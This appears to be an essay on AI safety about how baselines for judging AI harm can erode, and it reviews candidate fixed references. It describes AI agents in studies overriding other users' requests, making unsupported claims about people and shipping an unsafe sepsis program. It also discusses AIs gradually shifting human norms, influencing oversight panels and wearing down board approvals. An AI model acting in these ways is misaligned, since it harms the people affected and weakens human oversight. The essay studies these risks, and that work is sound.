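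Under its new method, the agency included in the baseline the existing dams, their past and present effects, and any operations it considered unavoidable. It then compared the proposed operations with a hypothetical way of running the same dams, and asked whether the difference alone would noticeably harm the fish. The agency would consider the rest of the fish's situation only if the answer was yes.

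Suppose a fish stock needs 40,000 fish to survive and has 46,000. Each ten-year plan reduces it by 3,000, which the agency counts as a small loss. The first plan leaves 43,000 fish, the second leaves 40,000, and the third leaves 37,000, which is too few. If each plan's losses become part of the next plan's baseline, the agency can approve all three.

The Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's rejection of this method in an April 2007 opinion, which it amended in April 2008. Judge Sidney Thomas wrote that the method would let a species disappear gradually as long as each step was modest enough, and called this a "slow slide into oblivion". The court left the faulty assessment in place while the agency had a year to redo it, according to *National Wildlife Federation v. NMFS*, a summary by the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission.

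The judges could reject the moving baseline because the law gave them another standard, whether the species would survive and recover. Few of the prices, habits and opinions that AI systems affect have a standard like that.

### Protections that nobody wrote down

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, these systems serve people reasonably well today because people deliberately steer them, through votes, strikes and what they buy, and because the systems need people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. If AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, who will also be less able to make them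 do so.

A baseline can easily leave out this dependence. Suppose the benefits office replaces its officials with software that makes the same decisions at the same speed. Payments, errors and waiting times match the baseline, but nobody is left who might refuse to carry out an unlawful cut. The designers probably never listed the possibility of refusal as a protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this kind of protection is hard to recognise because people have never seen a society without it.

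They also argue that a whole society can drift away from human interests while every AI correctly follows its own local goals. This drift is hard to measure because many social systems have no external reference point. Culture is the hardest case, since it shapes the preferences people would use to judge it.

A baseline can also hide the loss, depending on what it measures. Suppose the economy grows to five times its present size while workers' share falls from 60% to 15%. Their total income rises by a quarter, from 60 to 75 on a scale where today's economy is 100. A baseline in dollars would record only that gain and miss the three-quarters drop in workers' share, which a baseline in shares would show. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and they worry that prosperity would mask it.

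Protecting one quantity may also weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it can keep household budgets at their baseline. But people then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

This argument is about mechanisms and gives no measured rate of loss. The labour share has stayed roughly stable for over a century despite much automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, whereas AI could replace them in nearly all mental work, leaving them few other jobs to move to. The argument depends mainly on whether that happens.

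### Would people notice?

Some alignment researchers think that people with well-aligned AI advisers would notice the danger and respond. A shareholder or minister could ask an adviser whether a planned arrangement would leave them without power, and choose a different one if so. This wouldn't require much public spirit or cooperation, because powerful people generally want to stay powerful. If a company drifted from its owners' interests, the owners could still vote to change course.

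One reply is that firms that took the advice would lose to competitors that didn't. Suppose firm A tells its AI to make the firm as strong as possible, while firm B adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If only the stronger firm survives, the people in charge of B lose their firm, and the people in A may have already handed control to their AI.

But both firms might survive, and the condition might barely slow B's growth. If the firms start at the same size and B grows 0.1% a month more slowly, it will still be 89% of A's size after ten years. If B grows 2% a month more slowly, it will be only 9% of A's size. So the disagreement depends largely on how much human control slows a firm's growth and how much the market favours the largest firm. Nobody has good estimates of either for an economy run mostly by AI.

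Another reply is that oversight can erode. A board might let its AI skip one approval meeting, then another, because rivals move faster. Even if the AI warns the board each time, the board may still tell it to go ahead. The AI has obeyed throughout, but the board ends up with much less control than it would have accepted at the start. An adviser may also correctly identify a problem that no single client can fix, such as a tax system that no longer depends on workers.

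How soon people notice also depends on how far back they remember. If reviews fall by 1% a month, an official with two years in the office has seen a fall of 21%, and one with five years has seen 45%. If everyone leaves after two years, nobody will remember the original level. An AI adviser could supply the missing history from old records, but if it has learned from the same recent data as the managing AI, it will report that nothing unusual has happened.

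Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a broader sociological objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes AI's effects worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse them. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters striking in 2023 demanded limits on AI. Jedlička expects that skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

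This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect protections to last. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and his examples involve losses that people could see, such as jobs and wages. People are much less likely to strike over the loss of a review, especially one that claimants never knew existed. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-assisted surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow.

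### Following norms while changing them

Steven Byrnes, who raised the earlier objection about AI changing people's wishes, describes how an AI could erode protections while sincerely respecting social norms. He imagines an AI that wants both to maximize pleasure and to behave in ways that people approve of. The first motive alone might lead it to put everyone on a drug drip, which today's norms forbid. But the AI could slowly and unintentionally shift those norms until they allowed something close to it.

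Suppose today's norm is at 0 and the AI's preferred world is at 100. People tolerate behaviour up to 1 point from the current norm, and the norm then moves to match whatever the AI does. An AI that always moves as far as people tolerate towards its preferred world gets there in 100 steps, without ever being more than 1 point from the norm at the time. Over the same 100 steps, an AI that moves 1 point in a random direction each time would typically end up about 10 points from where it started. Removing the preference therefore slows the drift a great deal, but it doesn't return the norm to 0.

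The speed also depends on how closely norms follow behaviour. If norms close only a tenth of the gap each time, the first AI needs 1,000 steps. Yakura and colleagues found that people have started to use words that ChatGPT uses especially often, but speech habits are probably much easier to change than beliefs about what is cruel or dishonest.

One could instead train an AI to share people's overall sense of which influences are good and which are bad. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough, because the AI could gradually shift that sense too. He worries that a desire to respect norms would only weakly restrain an AI that has other goals and can affect the norms, though he says this mixture of motives might turn out fine.

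### Experiments with teams of AIs

Two studies from late 2026 test whether groups of AIs do worse than a single AI in the same situation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of one project manager and eight coders. All ran on the same Claude model and shared the same goals.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program treated only 27 patients with sepsis, at $4,000 each, and discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would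 be $1,445.

Teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent, or about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's result on one task was a poor guide to how its teams would behave on another.

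Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did discover this. Across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

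This comes close to showing that agents can cause harm as a group even when each one behaves acceptably. Each coder mostly kept to its assigned part of the program, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe as sensible instruction-following in itself. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

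What counts as harm depends on a baseline here too. In this study, that baseline is the single agent's choice. A program that catches fewer cases also tends to cost less, so a hospital manager who cared mainly about cost might prefer the team's program. Few people would accept 17 more missed cases of a condition that the task describes as fatal when missed, but a 3-point gap in news recommendations is more debatable. The study covers only Claude models.

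Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person. They tested five models from three companies in 77 scenarios. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget, programmers' agents shared a queue for releasing code, patients' agents competed for clinic appointments, and personal assistants arranged group orders or bookings. In each case, the comparison was a single agent serving everyone. These are the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send each other messages:

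| Situation and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code releases, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code releases, share of the best possible value | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
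| Clinic, success when facts arrive over several calls | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, success when facts arrive over several calls | Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

Some agents behaved considerately but still produced bad results. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline at the clinic, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment. In the computing task, Opus 5 never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, but its teams achieved less than half of what the single agent did. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

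Other conduct was plainly unacceptable. In the personal-assistant task, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their team runs, according to an AI judge whose assessments nobody checked against human judgements. Paliskara and colleagues therefore show that separate agents can leave a group worse off, but only some of their evidence concerns agents that each behaved well.

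The clinic results also suggest that having many agents wasn't the only cause of the failures. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions.

Both studies are relevant to allowances granted per agent, because they show that acceptable parts can add up to an unacceptable whole. Neither tests rebasing, because every run starts afresh and a bad result never becomes the baseline for the next. To test rebasing, researchers would need to run the same team for many rounds, starting each round from the last one's result, and compare it with a team that kept the original standard.

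### When change is an improvement

A falling number doesn't necessarily mean a loss. People have dropped many old norms for good reasons, and a baseline fixed in 1950 would have preserved smoking in hospitals and discrimination at work. Kulveit and colleagues note that modern Western ideas of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

The cut from 100 reviews to 30 might be an improvement too. Suppose 10 of every 100 refusals by the software are wrong, and an official who reviews a wrong refusal corrects it 80% of the time. If officials review every refusal, 2 mistakes remain. If the software improves so that only 2 refusals in 100 are wrong, reviewing 30 at random leaves about 1.5 mistakes, and claimants are slightly better off. Without that improvement, the same cut leaves 7.6 mistakes.

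A designer could therefore measure uncorrected mistakes instead of reviews. This fits the purpose better, but it may leave out something claimants value for its own sake, such as having a person hear their case. Someone would also have to keep finding the mistakes, which was the reviewers' job.

To test whether people endorse a change, researchers could show claimants the first and last arrangements side by side, with the error rates, the savings and who received them. If claimants accepted every yearly cut but reject the total, that suggests erosion. A preference for the new arrangement is evidence of endorsement if it persists after claimants learn that an AI with a stake in the result promoted it.

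People who have lived with the change may have adapted to it, as the young fishers did, so it would help to ask newcomers too, and to compare their answers with what people said before the change about which reforms they would accept. Requiring all these views to agree would be too cautious, as requiring unambiguous desirability was in Bob's case. Where the views differ, the order of events can help. If the office cut reviews because the software had improved, the records should show fewer mistakes before the cuts began.

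The direction of many small changes can also suggest whether an AI's operator influenced them. If the operator had no influence over 100 independent changes, and each was equally likely to help or hurt the operator, the chance that at least 70 would help is about 1 in 25,000. Such a pattern would make luck an unlikely explanation, but there could still be an honest one, because greater efficiency can benefit both operators and the public.

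Finally, people's acceptance of a change is better evidence that they want it when they could still reverse it. If the office has dismissed its reviewers and nobody remembers how to check a claim, the fact that claimants have stopped asking for reviews is weak evidence that they no longer want them.

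## What could serve as a reference instead?

A replacement for the no-AI baseline has to give AI systems a fixed point of comparison without requiring anyone to reconstruct a world that no longer exists. The two German petrol stations are a useful test case for the candidates because their margin was 100 before pricing software arrived and 128 once both stations used it.

### A dated record

The simplest replacement is a file in which people record, on some date, the prices, rules and stated preferences that matter to them. They then compare every AI with that record. For the petrol stations, the file would contain the margin of 100 from 2016, the year before pricing software became widely available. Both stations are then 28 above the reference, and neither can justify its margin by citing the other's. German stations have had to report their price changes to a public authority since 2013,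 so an outsider could check the figure.

A record works best for a quantity that has few legitimate reasons to change, all of them measurable. The file should therefore contain the margin rather than the pump price, which moves with the price of oil. Margins can also change for legitimate reasons. Suppose wages and rents have risen so much that a station without software would now need a margin of 115. The software's real effect is then 13, and a designer who kept the reference at 100 would penalise both stations for their higher wages and rents.

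The obvious fix is to index the record to costs, but this works only if AI systems have little influence over the numbers in the index. If the designer uses the average margin of all shops, and half of those shops run software that has raised their margins by 28%, the index rises by 14% and the record moves from 100 to 114. Half of the software's effect is then part of the baseline.

Recorded preferences go out of date faster than recorded prices. Hardly anyone in 2016 had a view on chatbots, today's young adults were too young for most surveys, and people who have since changed their minds for good reasons would be held to their old answers. The record also contains only what somebody thought to write down, which would probably leave out the ability of officials who administer benefits to refuse an unlawful order.

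### Places kept free of AI

A regulator could instead keep part of the world free of AI. It might pick 50 German towns at random and bar pricing software from every petrol station in them. These towns would face the same wages, rents and oil prices as the rest of the country, so their margins would keep the baseline up to date without a forecast. If margins vary between towns with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 50 towns would typically be off by about 2.8 points, which is small next to a rise of 28 points.

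The regulator has to choose whole towns because one station's software affects what its rival can charge. Some of the effect still reaches the protected towns, since drivers cross town boundaries and chains set prices for whole regions. If margins in those towns rise by a fifth as much as they do elsewhere, they reach 105.6, and the software's measured effect shrinks from 28 to 22.4.

Keeping people away from AI is harder than keeping petrol stations away from it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly took some people off Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But the experimenters, led by Hunt Allcott, included only people who would leave for four weeks for $102 or less, roughly three in five of those they asked. This excluded the people most attached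 to Facebook, just as METR's experiment lacked the keenest AI users. Those who left Facebook also still had friends who used it.

The cost depends on how small an effect the regulator wants to detect. It needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If the average salary is $60,000 and going without AI costs people 29% of it, the figure METR's median respondent named, the AI-free group costs about $27 million a year for one occupation.

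Consent may be a bigger obstacle than money. Adults can volunteer to go without AI, but volunteers are unrepresentative, and somebody else has to decide for schoolchildren and for patients too ill to be asked. Doctors normally stop a trial once the treatment is clearly better than the alternative. By the same reasoning, the more AI would help a group, the harder it is to justify keeping that group without it.

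Towns could share the burden by taking turns, each giving up the software for one year in ten. But this would measure a world where AI has just been switched off, which can differ greatly from one that never adopted it, as the market for junior programmers showed. Permanent groups without the software avoid this problem, and would probably work best in separate local markets such as petrol.

### One allowance for all

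The twenty AIs at the benefits office could do so much damage partly because each had its own allowance. If they had shared a single allowance of one review per 100, counted from the first month, 99 reviews would remain no matter how many AIs the office added. American law has treated air pollution this way since 1977.

The US Clean Air Act sets national limits on pollutants, but some areas are much cleaner than the limits require. To keep their air from getting as dirty as the limits allow, Congress let pollution there rise only by a fixed amount, called an *increment*, above a baseline. The baseline is generally the air quality when a company first applies to build a major source of pollution in the area.

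The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 regulation, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers*, sets the increment for fine particles. In most clean areas, the annual average may rise by up to 4 micrograms per cubic metre, so an area with a baseline of 4 has a ceiling of 8. The national limit still applies. The agency lowered it to 9 in 2024, according to its *Effective Permitting Tools for Fine Particulate Matter* (2025), so the average in an area with a baseline of 7 may rise by only 2.

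All sources in the area share the same increment of 4 micrograms. After the first application, increases from both large and small sources use up the increment, and reductions restore it. Once it is used up, regulators can't issue further permits until emissions fall. The 24-hour average has a separate increment, which can be used up at a different rate. In one case, shown in a table from the Texas Secretary of State, sources had used at most 1.1 of the 4 micrograms allowed for the annual average, but 6 of the 9 allowed for the 24-hour average. An allowance for AIs would likewise need to cover short spikes as well as long-term averages.

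Suppose a regulator lets all pricing software together raise petrol margins by at most 5 points above their 2016 level of 100. When the first station adopts the software, the margin doesn't rise. If a second station adopted it too, the margin would rise to 128, above the ceiling of 105, so the regulator refuses permission or makes the stations change their software. Nobody has to divide the 28 points between the stations or work out what one algorithm would do without the other.

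A ceiling also makes it unnecessary to separate AI's effects from everyone else's. The second part of law professor John-Mark Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2006) argues that if regulators took the American scheme's ceilings seriously, it would not matter whether old factories, new ones or anything else had caused an excess. The drawback is that AI operators may have to cut back because of something they didn't cause, such as a rise in rents.

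In practice, Stensvaag found that officials rarely measured and recorded a baseline, and had published no local ceilings. They checked compliance by modelling emissions rather than testing the air. The agency had argued that monitoring was often infeasible or inaccurate, although a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that the law required monitoring.

An error in the baseline shifts the ceiling by the same amount. In an example from the first part of Stensvaag (2005), pollution by coarser particles is allowed to rise 17 micrograms above the baseline. If somebody sets the baseline 10 micrograms too high, pollution can actually rise by 27. A company that wants to build therefore gains from a high baseline, and so would an AI company that measured "normal" prices just before launching its product.

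The scheme also favours early arrivals. If one recommender shifts users' views by 28 points and uses up the whole allowance, the regulator has to turn away a better one that arrives a year later. Permits that expire would help. A deeper problem is that the scheme needs a regulator who can refuse systems and a total that someone can measure, which is possible for petrol margins but mostly not for tastes and opinions.

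### Entitlements in place of forecasts

Some comparisons don't need a prediction, because they concern what people have a right to. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it makes someone worse off than they would be in the expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better off. But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, so the same proposal can be a threat in one sense and an offer in the other. The first two cases below are Nozick's, and the petrol case is invented.

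| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what morality requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An owner who beats a slave every day will skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour | Offer | Threat |
| A dealer who usually sells drugs for money will now supply them only if the customer beats someone up | Threat | Offer, if the dealer shouldn't sell drugs at all |
| Stations that have charged a margin of 128 for a year will charge 115 to drivers who let the software track them | Offer | Threat, if drivers have a right to a competitive price |

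Nozick thought that both the owner and the dealer were making threats. He suggested using as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient of the proposal would prefer. That works for the slave, who would rather not be beaten at all, and for the customer, who would rather pay money. The rule is risky for AI systems because they can influence what people prefer. For example, drivers who have never known a margin of 100 may see the discount as generous.

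Critics have attacked both baselines. Alan Wertheimer argued in 1987 that what someone has come to expect can't settle whether a proposal is coercive, and that courts judging such cases look to people's rights. Under a purely predictive baseline, anyone who mistreats people for long enough can make relief from the mistreatment count as an offer, so the baseline still erodes. David Zimmerman objected in 1981 that the moral baseline requires people to settle who has a right to what before they can say whether anyone is being coerced, so two people who agree on every fact may still disagree. He preferred to ask whether the proposer is keeping someone from a better situation that they could otherwise have had. Asking this about an AI again requires describing a world without it.

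Legal rights avoid part of this dispute because a legislature or court has already decided them. If claimants have a legal right to have each refusal reviewed by an official, the benefits office can't cut reviews at all, whatever other offices do. Entitlements work best as a reference in this case. They work poorly for the petrol stations, because competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on prices but gives drivers no right to any particular margin. If the two algorithms arrived at 128 without an agreement, the stations may not have broken any law.

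Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar floor for AI systems. They would train an AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would judge it on these qualities by outside evidence, such as how its forecasts turn out, and not by people's approval. No improvement in results would justify dishonesty, so the AI could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

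They make one practical concession. They accept a standard of integrity that only has to be higher than the surrounding society's, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Kazeev and Phan reply that outside evidence still determines the direction of the standard, and that developers should make it stricter when they can. But a standard tied to society's can fall with it. If an AI stays 10 points above a society whose standard drops from 60 to 40, the AI's standard drops from 70 to 50.

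An honest pricing algorithm could still charge 128, so minimum standards for each AI need to be paired with rules for the group. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of single agents miss collusion between them. It proposes a published set of rules that state who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how people review the evidence. For petrol, such a rule might forbid software from matching a rival's price cut within an hour, since instant matching makes undercutting pointless. An inspector could check response times without knowing what the margin should be. However, the software might follow the rule and find another way to keep prices high, in which case the rule would not protect drivers.

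### A baseline that people can revise

Records, allowances and entitlements go out of date, so someone must be able to change them. Under an agreed procedure, the old baseline stands until a named body publicly replaces it and gives reasons. For the petrol stations, a panel of drivers, station owners and competition officials could review the 2016 margin every five years. If rents had risen, the panel might raise the baseline from 100 to 112.

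This differs from automatic rebasing because somebody has to make the decision and answer for it, but that may not be much protection. The Clean Air Act let state governors ask the federal agency to redraw the areas that share a baseline. Dividing a large area could cancel the baseline in any part that the first polluter didn't significantly affect, and the next applicant there would start a new one. Stensvaag counted at least 20 states that had redrawn their areas by 2005. The agency had not refused any request in more than 20 years.

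Massachusetts had one statewide area for nitrogen dioxide, and its increment had been in use since December 1988. In 1991 the agency approved dividing the area into 351 cities and towns, only four of which had a polluter that set the baseline. In the other 347, any pollution that small sources had added over those three years became part of the baseline. In its notice, the agency described the change as uncontroversial and said that it didn't increase the increment in any area. Stensvaag argues that the change did increase it in effect, because the ceiling in those towns would now be higher. Everyone had followed the procedure, and few members of the public would have noticed that the change had weakened their protection.

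AI may also influence the people who decide. A pricing company could supply the panel's cost figures, draft its options or advise its members. Suppose that, without AI influence, 45 of the panel's 100 members would vote for a higher baseline. An AI would have to persuade 6 of the 55 opponents (11%) to reach a simple majority, and 22 of them (40%) to reach two thirds. The higher threshold makes manipulation harder, but it also blocks a change that 60 members sincerely want.

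The timing of revisions involves a similar trade-off. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes democratic institutions for taking years or decades to renegotiate rules while technology changes quickly. It calls for faster revision, supported by models of people's values that can tell a change someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation, but describes such models as still mostly theoretical. Until they work, faster revision is risky, because protection can erode faster the more often a review simply accepts the current level.

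Kazeev and Phan's more basic objection is that people with bad values may simply endorse those values in a fair negotiation. Some limits can therefore be kept outside the ordinary procedure. For example, the panel could be required to publish the 2016 figure beside every proposal and hold a public vote before going more than 10 points above it. Revision works best when the reasons for a change are facts that outsiders can verify, such as rents, and is weakest when the main reason is that people have got used to something.

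### The judgement of those affected

The last candidate replaces an outside reference with the judgment of the people concerned. In its simplest form, an AI may change someone's life or wishes as long as that person approves. A more cautious version limits how much the AI may shape what people come to want.

Kanwal and Tran combine the two. They hold that people form many of their preferences by interacting with the world, so an AI that people use every day can't avoid influencing them. Their AI would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

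- It may not set the person's short-term wants too strongly against their longer-term values.
- The person, looking back at the end, should not reject how things went.
- Its influence on their preferences must stay within a budget.
- It may not add to factual errors that shape what they want.
- The less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The budget is the part that works like a baseline. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, π the AI's policy, and π₀ a baseline policy. The AI's influence at time t is the distance between the preferences one would expect under each,

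Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

and the AI has to keep Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step and ΣΔ(t) ≤ B overall.

Suppose a recommender reduces someone's interest in long articles by 1 point a month, when the baseline policy would have left it unchanged. Let δ be 5 and B be 50. The influence is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and 6 in the sixth, when it exceeds δ. Without that limit, the recommender could continue until the tenth month, when the running total reaches 55 and exceeds B. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the total distance from the baseline path at any moment, which protects better against slow drift because small steps add up.

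The measured effect then depends on the baseline policy π₀, which the paper leaves open. It might mean minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, what a human tutor would do. The paper also warns that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when the path they are already on includes addiction or discrimination. Another problem arises when either of two recommenders would have shifted a user's view on its own. If π₀ removes only one AI, the other still causes the shift, so both score zero and stay within budget.

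The retrospective test has a different weakness, because the AI has already changed the person who looks back. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve of everything that made him one. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, but they may not understand a change they haven't experienced.

An AI could influence any version of this judgement, if Steven Byrnes is right that it could gradually shift people's sense of which influences are good. One response is to build an AI that gives people information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive but thinks it would make the AI much less useful. To explain something new and difficult, a good teacher has to care whether the student understands, notice confusion and try another approach. A teacher who does this is trying to change the student's beliefs, which often changes what the student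 wants.

Byrnes is looking for a concept precise enough to restrain a very capable AI, but a weaker system may not need one. A film recommender doesn't have to teach anyone anything, so its designers could bar it from optimising users' future tastes without losing much. Judgement also works well for small, reversible changes that people can see, such as a new layout for an app.

It does little for the petrol stations. The algorithms raise margins without changing what drivers want, so a limit on influence would not apply. Drivers could judge the price, but they see only the total at the pump, and after a year at 128 most would probably consider it normal.

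### Five tests

The table's answers apply to competently run schemes, and "yes" is always the better answer. The entitlements row covers legal or moral rights, not what people have come to expect.

| Reference | Works without a no-AI world | Ends the regress | Stops cumulative loss | Allows endorsed change | Outsiders can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
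| AI-free groups | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared allowance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Entitlements | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Agreed revision | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Judgement or limit on influence | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Most of these alternatives don't depend on a world without AI. Records and shared allowances need only a past measurement, and entitlements need only a rule. People can give their judgement without imagining a no-AI world, and a revising panel can decide without knowing what would have happened in one, though it may want to know. AI-free groups are themselves a small no-AI world, which someone has to build and maintain. A budget for influence needs a baseline policy, and with several AIs that may have to be a policy without any of them.

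Records, allowances and entitlements all end the regress, because a figure from 2016 or a legal right doesn't depend on what any AI does today. A revisable baseline also ends it, because it stays fixed between reviews. AI-free groups end it only if little of AI's influence reaches them. Judgement doesn't end it, because each AI would defer to people's wishes, which the other AIs are helping to shape.

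Records and shared allowances stop cumulative loss in whatever they cover, however many AIs there are. AI-free groups reveal a loss as long as they remain different from everyone else, but spillover gradually hides it. Entitlements prevent only losses that violate somebody's rights, so margins could climb from 100 to 128 without a breach. Agreed revision stops the loss between reviews, but each review can restart it. A fixed budget would stop one AI from gradually shifting someone's preferences, but approval alone wouldn't.

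**Endorsed change.** A dated record rules out all changes, including welcome ones. A shared allowance permits welcome changes until it runs out. AI-free groups allow for changes that would have happened without AI, but not for those that people welcome because of AI. Entitlements let people accept any change that violates no right, and often let them waive a right too. Agreed revision and judgement are meant to let people change the standard, but neither can guarantee that the endorsement is their own.

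**Outside checks.** Anyone can compare a published record with today's prices. Outsiders could also check use against a shared allowance, but the American regulators' missing ceilings suggest there might be no limit to check against. In a protected town, measuring margins is easier than making sure that nobody uses AI. Anyone can read a law, but reading it won't settle a moral dispute. People who attend a panel's meetings may not learn who influenced its members. Preferences are the hardest to check because nobody observes them directly, and the estimate may come from the AI whose influence is in question.

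No row is "yes" throughout, but some schemes can cover the weaknesses of others. For petrol, a regulator could start with the recorded 2016 margin of 100 and allow all software together to add up to 5 points. That stops the slide but doesn't allow for higher rents, so a panel would review the baseline every five years. The regulator would also maintain 50 protected towns, so that the panel doesn't have to rely on the stations' own accounts. Suppose margins in those towns have reached 112. The panel moves the baseline to 112 and the ceiling to 117, and stations at 128 are still 11 over. Without the protected towns, the panel might have believed that rents explained the whole rise to 128. The regulator also needs to keep the 2016 record to tell how far the baseline has moved after several reviews.

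Influence on opinions is harder to cover, because few people are out of AI's reach and nobody can say what the right opinion would be. A minimum standard of accuracy and honesty would still work, since it applies to what the AI tells people and not to what they believe afterwards. Dated surveys could show how far opinions have moved in total, and a shared limit on personalised persuasion would at least cap something regulators can count. People could decide for themselves within those bounds.

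Combining two schemes adds little if both fail for the same reason. For example, if a panel revises the baseline according to what people currently approve of, an AI that can change what people approve of can defeat both safeguards. A panel that must also explain any departure from a ten-year-old survey is harder to influence, because an AI can't change the answers people have already given, as long as someone outside its control keeps the original file.
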